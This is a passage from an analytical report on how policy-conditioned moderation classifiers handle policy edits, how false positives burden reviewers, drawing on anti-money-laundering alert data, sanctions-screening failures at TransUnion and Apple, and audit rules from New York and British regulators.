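| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reasoning | 67.2% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly responded to the policy, but each got only about half of the pairs right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored worse than coin flips would, so it often gave the same verdict under both policies. Human reviewers were right 89% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better. Some of the errors may come from misreading the image. A model that misses a car's number plate will pass the photograph under every privacy policy, even if it applies the rules correctly.

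The researchers' own model, PolicyShiftGuard, ranked first, partly because half of the test used the same family of policies as its training. On the other half, which used unfamiliar policies, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3%. It still got more pairs right on that half than Gemini 3 Flash did, 70.4% compared with 55.9%.

Its training used pairs too. For each image, the model produces a score for "violation" under a policy that forbids the image and another under a policy that allows it. A penalty applies unless the first score exceeds the second by a set margin:

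```
penalty = max(0, margin − (score_forbidden − score_allowed))
```

If the margin is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. If the second score falls to 0.7, the penalty disappears. A model that recognises dangerous-looking images and ignores the policy will produce two equal scores and always receive the full penalty of 1. When Song and colleagues left this penalty out and kept the rest of the training, the average F1 of the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. More examples therefore weren't enough by themselves, and the model improved when its training also compared the two policies directly.

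### New bans and new permissions

*SingGuard*'s training also used edited rules, and a fifth of the reward in its reinforcement learning depended on naming the right rule. It had higher average accuracy than Qwen3-VL-8B on changing rules, but the result was uneven. The test had four groups of 500 items.

| Usual verdict and verdict under the active policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
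| Usually unsafe, still banned by a new rule | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Usually safe, newly banned | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Usually safe, still allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Usually unsafe, newly allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |

The whole improvement came from items the model should have flagged. SingGuard was much better at enforcing new bans, though it still missed 43% of newly banned items. It was slightly worse at letting allowed content through, but on newly allowed content the difference was only eight items out of 500, which could easily be chance. The training may have made the model more likely to flag content in general, as well as better at applying rules.

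If this pattern holds elsewhere, a company that uses a specially trained model will see some effect when it tightens its policy, but when it relaxes the policy, it may keep punishing users for things it now allows. The policy's author can't know in advance which deleted rules the model will still enforce, and users can't look those rules up in the published policy, though continued enforcement might help if a rule was deleted by accident.

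### Changing the precedents instead

CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, avoids this problem by leaving the policy text out of the final decision. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it classifies posts by comparing them with earlier decisions. A model called NoteCap first reduces a post to its topic, main claim, style and most suspicious phrases. CaseLaw then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 that moderators have labelled. Each of these precedents has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label if the new post meets that threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no precedent qualifies.

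Moderators change the policy by finding the precedents that the change affects and relabeling them. Suppose the company decides that sadness about a break-up no longer counts as hostility between men and women. Once moderators relabel old posts about missing a former boyfriend, similar new posts will get votes for "safe", even though no model has changed.

The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then exempted posts that express sadness without hostility, encourage understanding, give legal information or discuss one person factually, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. Class-RAG, the strongest competitor, fell from 79.5% to 66.0% in precision and from 78.6% to 66.1% in recall.

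The comparison is fair only if the other systems were also updated to reflect the change. CaseLaw received revised labels for its precedents, about 8,000 if the changes were evenly spread. Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the old labels for one competitor, which supplies a language model with labelled examples. Llama Guard has fixed categories, so there was nothing to update. Class-RAG also has an editable library, but they don't say whether anyone edited it, or whether the fine-tuned model was retrained on new labels. It is also unclear whether the model that worked from a written policy received the four exemptions, since they say they used the exemptions only to set up the test.

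As a rough calculation, suppose a system is right with probability *r* before the policy change and gives the same labels afterward. For the 80% of posts whose correct labels stay the same, it is still right with probability *r*. For the other 20%, its previously correct answers are now wrong, and its previous mistakes match the new label about one time in three, because there are three levels other than the old correct one.

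```
expected score = 0.8 × r + 0.2 × (1 − r) / 3
```

This estimate uses average recall in place of accuracy and assumes that the changes and mistakes are evenly spread, so it could be off by a few points.

| System | Recall before | Expected if nothing adapted | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 49.8% | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| Old labelled examples | 64.9% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
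| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 68.2% | 82.8% |

The estimate is very close to the results for Llama Guard and the system with old examples, neither of which could have adapted. The fine-tuned model and Class-RAG ended only two or three points above it, so they probably relied mostly on the old labels. The test therefore shows that changing precedents works, but not that CaseLaw adapts better than a competitor with the same new information. It also isn't good evidence about editing a written policy.

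CaseLaw also requires much more work than a text edit. Moderators have to find and review thousands of old decisions, and a ban on something entirely new would have no precedents at first. The system's average F1 was 64.0% with a library of 1,000 posts, compared with 83.8% with 40,000. In return, the company can see exactly which decisions it has changed.

### Replacing the whole policy

A model may adapt more easily to a policy on a completely different subject than to a small edit. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrieves passages from the policy, then has one language model argue that the content breaks the rules and another defend it. After two rounds, a third model judges the debate and scores the threat.

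The researchers replaced CourtGuard's AI safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and gave it 100 edits to Wikipedia articles, half of them vandalism. One edit to a page on the word "pawn" described it as "the weak person in a game of chess". CourtGuard classified this as silly vandalism because the sentence repeated what the page already contained and cited no source. CourtGuard judged 90% of the edits correctly without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which doesn't use a debate, also scored 90%, and the general model gpt-oss-20b scored 86%.

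So a new document was enough to give these models a new task. But four more correct answers out of 100 could be luck, and the general model's high score suggests that the task is fairly easy. Wikipedia's rules are public and well known, and a model may have learned during training what vandalism looks like. The new policy also rarely conflicts with ordinary ideas of bad behaviour. Deleting the ban on silly additions and giving the system the pawn sentence again would have been more informative.

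Suleymanov and colleagues also tested CourtGuard on 33 difficult privacy and copyright cases, with European law as the policy. A legal expert agreed with it in 31 of them (93.9%). But the expert was reviewing CourtGuard's written reasoning, and might have agreed less often when judging the cases without it.

### Testing an edit before release

These results suggest that a company should treat each edit to a content policy as a change that may not work. A bank's regression tests mainly catch results that changed by mistake, but a platform with a policy-conditioned classifier also needs to look for verdicts that should have changed and didn't. Moderators will miss these verdicts if they read only the listings whose labels differ between the old and new policies.

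The policy team should write down the expected verdicts before it runs the classifier with the new text. For the marketplace's ban on contact lenses, the test might use four groups.

| Test cases | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | Sealed contact lenses for sale | Safe before, violation after |
| Similar, but should not change | Lens cases, glasses, a question about lens prices | Safe before and after |
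| Covered by other rules | The amoxicillin listing | Violation before and after |
| Same rules in another order | All of the above | Same verdicts as in the original order |

The reordered text also shows the team how many labels change even when the rules stay the same. Suppose reordering the old policy changes the labels of 120 listings out of 10,000, and the new policy changes 150. Most of those 150 changes may have nothing to do with contact lenses. The team can check by counting how many involve lenses.

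The groups have to be fairly large. If the classifier gets 90 of 100 changed cases right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If none of 300 unrelated listings changes its label, the true rate of unwanted changes could still be as high as 1%. Across 3.5 million listings, a 1% rate would mean 35,000 unwanted changes.

Relaxing a rule needs a separate test, because SingGuard's gains on new bans didn't extend to new permissions. If the marketplace decides to allow antibiotics and simply deletes rule 1, the model may keep flagging them because of what it learned in training. The team could compare that version, on its own model, with one that includes the sentence "Users may offer prescription medicines for sale." The added sentence will probably work better because it gives the model a rule to apply. It would also help if the classifier cited the rule behind each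 flag. If it still flags medicines under some other rule after the edit, a person should check whether that rule really covers them or whether the model is still applying the old ban and citing a different rule.

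## False positives and the cost of reviewing them

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls as violations become rarer, and on a large platform violations may be much rarer than one post in a hundred. Suppose a platform checks one million posts, of which 0.1% break a rule, and its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It would correctly flag 900 posts and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of the posts sent to reviewers would break the rule.

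```
violations:    1,000,000 × 0.1%     = 1,000
true alerts:   1,000 × 90%          = 900
false alerts:  999,000 × 1%         = 9,990
precision:     900 / (900 + 9,990)  = 8.3%
```

About eleven of every twelve alerts are false. If a moderator needs two minutes to review each alert, reviewing them all takes 363 hours, which is a day's work for about 45 people. Roughly 42 of those 45 days of work are spent on harmless posts.

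Better recall would barely help, because precision would rise only to 9.1% even if the classifier caught every violation. For half of the alerts to be correct, its developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

Errors also add up across policies. Suppose the platform checks each post against twenty policies, and each check wrongly flags 0.5% of clean posts. If the errors are independent, the share of clean posts that get at least one flag is:

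```
1 − 0.995^20 = 9.5%
```

If twenty policies are each 99.5% accurate on clean posts and their errors are independent, almost one clean post in ten will go to a moderator. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that share. It would be only 0.5% if all twenty checks failed on the same posts. Testing the policies one at a time can't show how much the errors overlap, so a team has to run them all together to measure the combined rate. Banks have the same problem on a larger scale. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes one bank that runs its transactions through 70 to 100 rules.

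False flags accumulate for individual users too. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts at random, someone who writes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Writers on money laundering often say that 90 to 95% of banks' alerts are false positives, but the number is hard to trace. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* puts the rate at over 90%, *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) at possibly over 98%, and *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) at 95 to 98%. Each cites another publication for its figure. Murphy, Robu and Steinert (2020) put the rate above 90% for most banks in an article for the consultancy McKinsey, *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime*, but name no source.

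*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) gives the most careful account, putting the false positive rate at about 70 to 95%. Redhead, who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, took his estimates from a 2010 PwC paper, a 2018 EY survey, and articles by Bain and McKinsey, all firms that advise banks. In his 63 interviews, people most often put the rate at 80 to 90% for conventional systems. It had apparently changed little in decades. The popular figure is therefore plausible, but it is closer to a shared professional estimate than to a count.

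It also measures something slightly different from the false positives in the platform example. A bank counts an alert as false when its investigators find nothing unusual or suspicious, so the count includes launderers they wrongly clear and leaves out honest customers they wrongly report. One specialist told Redhead that a customer will call about a fraud but "launderers don't leave a calling card", so banks seldom learn whether their investigators were right.

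The best counts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks. Nineteen banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about four for every hundred alerts. This ratio only approximates precision, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with an employee's tip. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this and related work, at a cost of about $2.4 billion.

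The share of alerts that lead to a report also varies widely between kinds of business. In the EY survey that Redhead cites, it was 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate clients, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of alerts raised by employees led to a report, probably because the employees had already ruled out the obvious innocent explanations.

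Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports. This figure probably understates how much the reports are used, because an investigator who finds a useful one in the report database may never contact the bank. Murphy and colleagues cite FinCEN's figure of 30,000 searches of that database a day.

Newer data suggest that the workload has persisted. PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024* (2024) found that British firms still had high volumes of false positives and backlogs of alerts, but it gives no rate for the UK. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* reports that a Bank Policy Institute survey that year found that a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At that average, the 4.7 million reports filed in fiscal year 2024 would have taken about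 100 million hours. The true total may be much lower, since the institute surveyed large banks and represents firms that want a lighter burden.

A system that raises many false alarms can still miss many of the cases it should catch. Murphy and colleagues describe a large North American bank whose model rated customers by risk. For every 100 customers the model rated high-risk, experts found that 72 didn't deserve the rating, and they added 57 whom the model had rated lower. (The article's text describes the 57 as a share of the lower-rated customers, but its chart ends with 85 high-risk customers, which fits only the reading given here.) The model had therefore found 28 of the 85 high-risk customers, so its precision was 28% and its recall was 33%.

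### Tuning a threshold

A bank can reduce false alerts by raising a threshold, but it usually loses some true alerts too. Suppose a check flags every account that receives at least 20 small transfers in a week. The table gives invented results for a year.

| Transfers in the week | Alerts | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 | 600 | 2 |
| 25 to 39 | 300 | 10 |
| 40 or more | 100 | 18 |

With a threshold of 25, the bank would have had 60% fewer alerts but missed 2 of its 30 reports. Compliance staff call this kind of test above-the-line testing because it uses only alerts the check has already raised.

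Reviewing flagged accounts can't show what the current threshold misses, so investigators also test below the line by reviewing a sample of accounts that the check did not flag, such as 300 with 15 to 19 transfers. If several look suspicious, the bank should lower the threshold. If none do, up to 1% of the accounts in that range could still be suspicious, or as many as 50 in a group of 5,000.

The specialists Redhead interviewed could finish the technical part of such a review within a month, but getting everyone's approval for the change took two or three months. Some mid-sized banks had kept the vendor's original settings. The head of monitoring at a European institution said that because of regular retuning, over 30% of its alerts led to reports, compared with the usual 2 to 10%. This is one manager's account of their own system.

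Banks can go too far in reducing alerts. Redhead notes that FinCEN has fined some for capping alerts at the number their existing investigators could handle, because the narrower thresholds missed activity the banks should have reported. A platform that raises its threshold whenever moderators fall behind is doing much the same. It should at least have someone read a sample of the posts it no longer flags.

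### What false alerts do to reviewers

A specialist at one vendor told Redhead that handling an alert typically accounts for over 90% of its cost. Banks often give the first review to new graduates in offshore offices. One former investigator compared the job to "drinking from a fire hose", and the work can become so routine that these reviewers grow less sensitive to risk.

In this way, false positives can lead to missed violations. The classifier in the first example flags 900 of the 1,000 violations. If tired moderators wrongly clear a fifth of those, the platform acts on only 720. The recall of the whole process is then 72%, though a test of the classifier alone would still show 90%.

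Reviewers who are unsure may also confirm alerts they should dismiss. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a criminal, but an unnecessary report seldom causes it trouble, so investigators file reports when in doubt. The police then have to deal with the false positives. These reports also make the bank's alerts look more accurate, because every alert that ends in a report counts as a true positive. Similarly, if a platform's moderators confirm doubtful flags to be safe, the classifier's measured precision will rise while the platform removes more harmless posts.

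### What machine learning has changed

Many banks now use machine learning to sort the alerts their rules produce. The model scores each new alert by comparing it with old ones that investigators reported or closed. The bank can then close the lowest-scoring alerts automatically or send the highest-scoring ones to investigators first.

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* reports one of the largest gains, 80% fewer false positives with over 90% of the true positives kept, on data from a real bank. Its researchers work for Feedzai, which sells this kind of software, so the result is a vendor's claim. If 40 of 1,000 alerts are true, those rates would give the following:

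| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Rules and model | 36 | 192 | 16% |

The investigators' work falls by more than three-quarters, but most of the remaining alerts are still false. The bank also has to explain to its supervisor why it closed four alerts that should have led to reports.

In a test at the Norwegian bank DNB, a model cut manual reviews by 51% but detected only 80% of suspicious cases, according to the review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025).

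The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* tried using a model's score both to close and to prioritize alerts from its less complex rules. A dedicated team checked the alerts that the model closed automatically, which is sensible because investigators no longer see those alerts and so can't correct the model's mistakes. Prioritizing alerts is safer than closing them, but it doesn't reduce the total number.

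Neither use can find a transaction that the rules never flagged. The model also learns from past decisions, including the defensive ones. If investigators used to report every cash-heavy restaurant just in case, the model will rank those restaurants highly and appear accurate when the investigators agree with it.

### Two errors in matching names

Banks argue about what counts as suspicious in money laundering, but sanctions screening has a definite right answer, since a customer either is or isn't the person on the list. True matches are extremely rare, with a median rate of 0.00004% in the Bank Policy Institute's study. If that is a share of all the names and payments screened, it is one in 2.5 million, and a check that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them would raise about 2,500 false alerts for each true match.

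TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, sold a service that warned merchants when a customer's name was on the sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife agreed on terms for a car at a Nissan dealership. The salesman then refused to sell it to Ramirez, saying he was on "a terrorist list", according to the court record that TransUnion (2020) filed with its appeal. The credit report had named two men on the OFAC list as matches, one of them a Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre born in 1951.

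According to *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, the software compared only first and last names, although thousands of law-abiding Americans share both names with someone on the list. TransUnion could have run a more accurate search, and an appeals court noted in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* that another court had warned the company about the practice in 2010. But merchants feared the heavy fines for dealing with someone on the list, while false matches harmed the customer.

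Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it had reported only a "potential match", which was literally true. The Court rejected that defence for the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to other businesses, and they could seek damages, according to the legal archive Oyez. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files.

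Apple made the opposite error. On 24 February 2015, OFAC added the Slovenian software company SIS to its sanctions list as a drug trafficker. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day and found no match. It later explained that its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). "D.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". OFAC attributes the failure to the capital letters, but its notice also reproduces the list entry as "SIS D.O.O.", so the full stops may have mattered as much.

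Apple's records had the same address for SIS as OFAC's list. They also had the full name of its owner, Savo Stjepanovic, whom OFAC had listed too. But Apple screened only people marked as developers, and he was marked as an "account administrator". Apple found the match only in February 2017, after improving its screening tool. By then SIS had moved its apps to two other companies, and Apple kept paying one of them for months. Apple made 47 payments in all and settled for $466,912, although the legal maximum was over $74 million.

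A programmer could have caught SIS by converting names to lower case, removing the full stops and dropping the company suffix:

```
"SIS DOO"     →  "sis"
"SIS d.o.o."  →  "sis"
```

That would fix Apple's error but risk TransUnion's, because many innocent companies could be called "Sis". Changing how closely two names must match mostly trades one error for the other. Both companies could have reduced their errors by checking facts other than names. A birth date could have distinguished Ramirez from a man born in 1951, and the address in Trzin could have confirmed the match with SIS. Apple has since adapted its tool to handle differences in spelling, capitalisation and national company suffixes, and it now screens the people and banks that receive payments.

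A platform can often do the same with context. "Can post today" may be an offer to ship antibiotics or a promise to write a blog entry, and checking the seller's other listings will distinguish the two better than any change to the threshold.

### A classifier's precision on live traffic

Developers usually publish precision on test sets with many violations. Lu and colleagues report that CaseLaw, the system that judges posts by comparing them with precedents, had a precision of 87.7% and a recall of 85.2% on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. It flagged 12% of the safe posts. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would depend on the share of posts that are unsafe, as follows.

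| Share of posts that break the policy | Precision |
|---|---|
| 75% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 87.7% |
| 10% | 44.1% |
| 1% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

On another test set, precision was 96.3%, even though the system still flagged 11% of safe posts. The published scores imply that about three-quarters of the posts in that set broke the policy, which accounts for most of the improvement in precision.

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic for this system. The benchmark is about hostility between men and women, so many of its safe posts are presumably on that subject and hard to judge. The system should raise far fewer false alerts on recipes and holiday photographs, but a platform has to measure that on its own posts. OpenAI published accuracy and F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard but no false positive rate, so nobody can calculate from those scores how many of its flags would be right on a particular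 platform.

A threshold chosen to give a certain precision has the same weakness. Suppose a team sets it so that precision and recall are both 90% on a sample in which 10% of posts are violations. The classifier then flags about 1.1% of clean posts. With the same recall and the same rate of false flags, its precision will be 7.5% where only 0.1% of posts are violations. Precision can also fall over time without any change in the model. If sellers learn that the marketplace bans contact lenses and stop listing them, true alerts will become rarer while false ones continue.

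### Whether a written verdict has a threshold

A bank's compliance officer can say exactly what changes when an alert threshold rises from 20 transfers to 25. Adjusting the threshold gives much less control over a classifier that reasons before it answers, because its scores bunch near 0 and 1.

CaseLaw is easier to adjust because each precedent has its own similarity threshold. Lu and colleagues set these thresholds by checking how each candidate value affected the number of violations caught and safe posts flagged. They gave stricter thresholds to precedents with only subtle signs of hostility. If one precedent keeps causing false alerts, a moderator can tighten its threshold without changing the others.

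With a policy-conditioned classifier, the team could instead rewrite the policy, for example from "posts that appear to offer medicines" to "posts that state a price or a way to obtain the medicine". This may cut false alerts, but the team can't know by how much until it tests the new wording. It also can't choose a setting halfway between the two wordings.

Bunched scores also make it harder to find missed violations. A bank samples accounts just below the threshold because suspicious ones are most likely to be there. If nearly every unflagged post scores close to 0, the moderation team has no similar group of borderline posts to sample. In the first example, the classifier misses 100 violations among 989,110 unflagged posts, or about one in 9,900. A moderator who read 10,000 of them at random, at two minutes each, would find about one violation in more than 300 hours of work.

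Reviewers could save time by reading only the unflagged posts that a second classifier flags, but this can't give a reliable estimate of recall because it leaves out violations that both classifiers miss. A small random sample can still reveal large failures. If 1% of unflagged posts broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would contain about three violations.

### Review first or block at once

A false positive takes two minutes of a moderator's time if the moderator reads the post before anything happens to it, but if software blocks posts immediately, the user has a harmless post taken down. In the first example, automatic blocking would take down 9,990 harmless posts along with 900 violations. If moderators reviewed the alerts first and wrongly upheld 5% of the false ones, the platform would remove about 500 harmless posts.

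Reviewing first has its own cost, because violations stay up in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged post is a violation, *L* the harm if a violation stays up until the review, and *W* the harm of wrongly blocking a harmless post for the same time. Blocking at once does less harm when:

```
p × L > (1 − p) × W,   or   p > W / (W + L)
```

If leaving a violation up and blocking a harmless post are equally bad, the platform should block only when a flag is more likely right than wrong. At a precision of 8.3%, blocking is justified only if leaving a violation up is at least eleven times as bad as blocking a harmless post. That may be true of instructions for an attack, but it is hardly true of a contact lens listing. The platform should estimate *p*, the probability that a flag is right, from a sample of its own flagged posts rather than from the model's scores, since the model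 may have given a score of 0.97 to thousands of harmless posts.

A platform can sometimes check content while the user continues, instead of blocking it or waiting for a person to review it. OpenAI sometimes does this with its reasoning model, and can step in later if the model finds something unsafe. This avoids delaying everyone because of a few violations, but some users will see unsafe content before the check finishes.

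A flag meant for review can also end up as a block. TransUnion flagged names to merchants and left the decision to them, but the salesman had no practical way to investigate, and his employer risked a fine if he guessed wrong. Moderators are in a similar position when they have ten seconds per post and get into trouble only for what they leave up. A platform can test whether its moderators are really reviewing posts by slipping ones it knows are harmless into the queue and counting how many they remove.

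### Auditing what a platform removed

Platforms notice over-removal less readily than missed violations. Users report offensive posts they see, but only its author can report that a harmless post was removed, and the author may not bother to appeal. An auditor therefore has to check the removed posts.

Suppose an independent auditor draws 400 removals at random and finds that 60 of the posts broke no rule. The estimated share of wrongful removals is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. On a platform that removes 10,000 posts a day, about 1,500 of those removals would be wrongful. The auditor should choose the sample, because a company that picked its own could leave out embarrassing cases. The reviewers also need the policy that applied on the day of each removal, or they may count a decision that was correct under last month's rule as a mistake.

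Reviewers should judge the posts without seeing the classifier's verdict or explanation, because either could sway them. But if every post in the sample is a removal, they already know the verdict. The auditor can hide it by mixing in posts that the platform left up.

Disagreements between reviewers limit how small an error rate they can measure. Lu and colleagues had a second moderator check a random tenth of the labels in each batch without seeing the first moderator's answers, and accepted the batch only if the two agreed more than 95% of the time. That is a strict standard for posts about relations between men and women, but if careful moderators differ on even 2% of harmless posts, one person's labels aren't enough to tell whether a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them or 0.1%. To measure rates that low, several people have to judge each flagged post and settle their differences.

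The classifier may also treat one group of users much worse than the overall figure indicates. If 20 of the 400 removed posts are in Portuguese and 8 of those were harmless, the estimated share of harmless posts among Portuguese removals is 40%, but the true share could be from about 20% to 60%. To narrow that range, the auditor would need a separate sample of a few hundred Portuguese removals and reviewers who can read them.

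## Records, explanations and audits

When an auditor finds that a platform wrongly removed a post, the auditor must then find out why. The policy may have been unclear, or the classifier may have misread it. An engineer may have loaded last month's version, or a tired moderator may have confirmed a bad flag. Each cause needs a different repair, and the auditor can't identify the cause from the removed post alone.

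The auditor therefore needs an audit trail, a stored record that lets an outsider reconstruct why a company made a decision and which version of the rule it applied. Bank examiners have for years asked for records of the data an automated check received, its logic, its thresholds and the reasons for them, the test results, the cases in which staff overruled the system, and the name of someone responsible for it.

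### What New York requires

The New York Department of Financial Services put most of these demands into Part 504, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, which took effect in January 2017. The regulation covers software that monitors completed transactions for suspicious activity and software that stops payments to people under US sanctions. It attributes the failures found in earlier investigations to weak governance and accountability among senior managers.

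| What the institution must have | A question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|
| Documents setting out the current checks, their assumptions and thresholds | Why does the check flag 20 small transfers in a week rather than 15? |
| A list of all relevant data sources, with controls on the transfer of data | Does the software receive every type of cash deposit? |
| End-to-end tests before and after launch | Did anyone follow a real transaction from start to finish? |
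| Procedures for changing the system | Who approved the new threshold, and when? |
| Written procedures for investigating alerts | Who may close an alert, and what must they record? |

Checking the data sources might have exposed the fault at Commonwealth Bank, because an auditor could have compared the codes the bank used for cash deposits with those in the search. An auditor who reviewed only the search logic would have found nothing wrong with it.

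The institution must also document what its sanctions software is meant to do, as Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation "Clarifying" Transaction Monitoring* (2016) notes, because code shows only what a check does. For example, nobody could have told from Starling's screening setting alone whether it left out people without UK links by mistake or on purpose.

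According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), the regulator's draft rule would have required monitoring programs to reflect all current laws, while the final rule lets institutions update their programs periodically. A program can therefore lag behind the law for a while without breaking the rule, so an auditor needs to know when each changed. The draft would also have banned institutions from changing a program because they lacked the staff to review its alerts. The final rule drops that ban but requires institutions to document their thresholds. If a bank raised a threshold in the month its backlog peaked, an examiner can ask why.

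Every April, the board or a senior officer must file a finding that the program complied, to the best of their knowledge, and the institution must keep the supporting records for five years. The regulator also dropped the draft's warning of criminal penalties for an officer who filed a false certification.

### What the federal guidance leaves out

Federal bank supervisors publish separate guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because it relied on a model. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with a new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which divides validation into three parts. Reviewers examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge",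 criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed.

Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and supervisors won't criticise them for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance also leaves out some of the systems most relevant to this report.

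| Automatic check | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| A program that adds up cash deposits and compares them with $10,000 | No, because it follows fixed rules |
| A statistical model that ranks money laundering alerts | Yes |
| A language model that reads a policy and writes out a verdict | Probably not, because it excludes generative AI |

The older guidance did not expressly exclude rule-based software, according to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions. Excluding it now makes some sense, since a reviewer can read the rules. Generative AI is much harder to inspect, but the supervisors excluded it too, because it is new and changing quickly. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the risks themselves. The supervisors plan to ask for information on banks'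 use of AI, including generative AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

This guidance therefore gives a platform a method to borrow rather than a finished checklist for its classifier. For example, the platform could compare the classifier's verdicts with those of independent reviewers, and have someone outside the development team criticise the policy text and the thresholds. Under the guidance, a bank should also validate a model it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret, and a platform that uses another company's classifier is in the same position.

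### Planting names in the data

Britain's FCA also tests the software itself, because a bank's system can be broken even when its documents are excellent. UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology will impact* describes a testing tool that the FCA announced in July 2022. The FCA supplies an artificial data set, and each firm loads it into its sanctions screening system. The FCA knows which names should raise an alert, so it can count the ones that don't.

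The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) describes an assessment of more than 90 firms, done partly with this tool. Some systems raised no alert for certain names on the official UK list, and some firms couldn't give a reasonable explanation for this. Several didn't understand how a vendor had set up their screening or when it updated the lists, so they couldn't tell whether they were checking the right names.

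The FCA published further results on 28 May 2026. Systems identified the sanctioned party in 90% of cases when the name matched the list exactly and in 75% when it had a small variation, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Systems can miss an exact match because many of them alter a name before comparing it. Some handled titles in a way that lowered the match score. Others left out one-word names or names with digits, or had a character limit too short for the longest names. WilmerHale's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Review of Firms’ Sanctions Systems and Controls* (2026) reports that non-Latin characters also caused problems.

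Some firms had to ask their vendor why a planted name had raised no alert. The test revealed the failure, but explaining it required a record of the settings. Better firms retested their systems after changes to the lists or the matching logic, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026). The FCA also wants clear ownership. WilmerHale advises firms to make a named senior manager responsible for sanctions risk and to send senior management regular figures on screening performance.

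Each firm loads the test data itself, so the result describes the live system only if the firm uses its live settings. A test with only sanctioned names can't measure how many innocent customers a system would flag, so a complete test also needs ordinary names.

An auditor could test the marketplace in a similar way. The auditor might plant listings that offer amoxicillin in plain English, with a misspelling, in Portuguese and in a video caption, along with complaints about pharmacy prices, which should stay up. The auditor would have to judge the results against the policy in force that day. Reasonable people can disagree about a post, so the auditor should plant clear cases and treat borderline ones separately.

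### Bamberger's warning

In 2010, the law professor Kenneth Bamberger argued that compliance software could hide the risks it was supposed to control. Butler and O'Brien (2018), in *Understanding RegTech for Digital Regulatory Compliance*, quote his argument and reply to it.

Bamberger accepted that the software was powerful, but he worried that programmers have to interpret legal requirements to write the code. A manager may mean one thing by a term while an engineer builds something else into the database. The finished system then gives users a result, such as a risk figure or a screen with no alerts, without showing the uncertainty behind it. People tend to trust a computer's output, especially when it suits them, and outsiders can't see enough of the system to object. Bamberger thought all this had played a critical part in the financial crisis.

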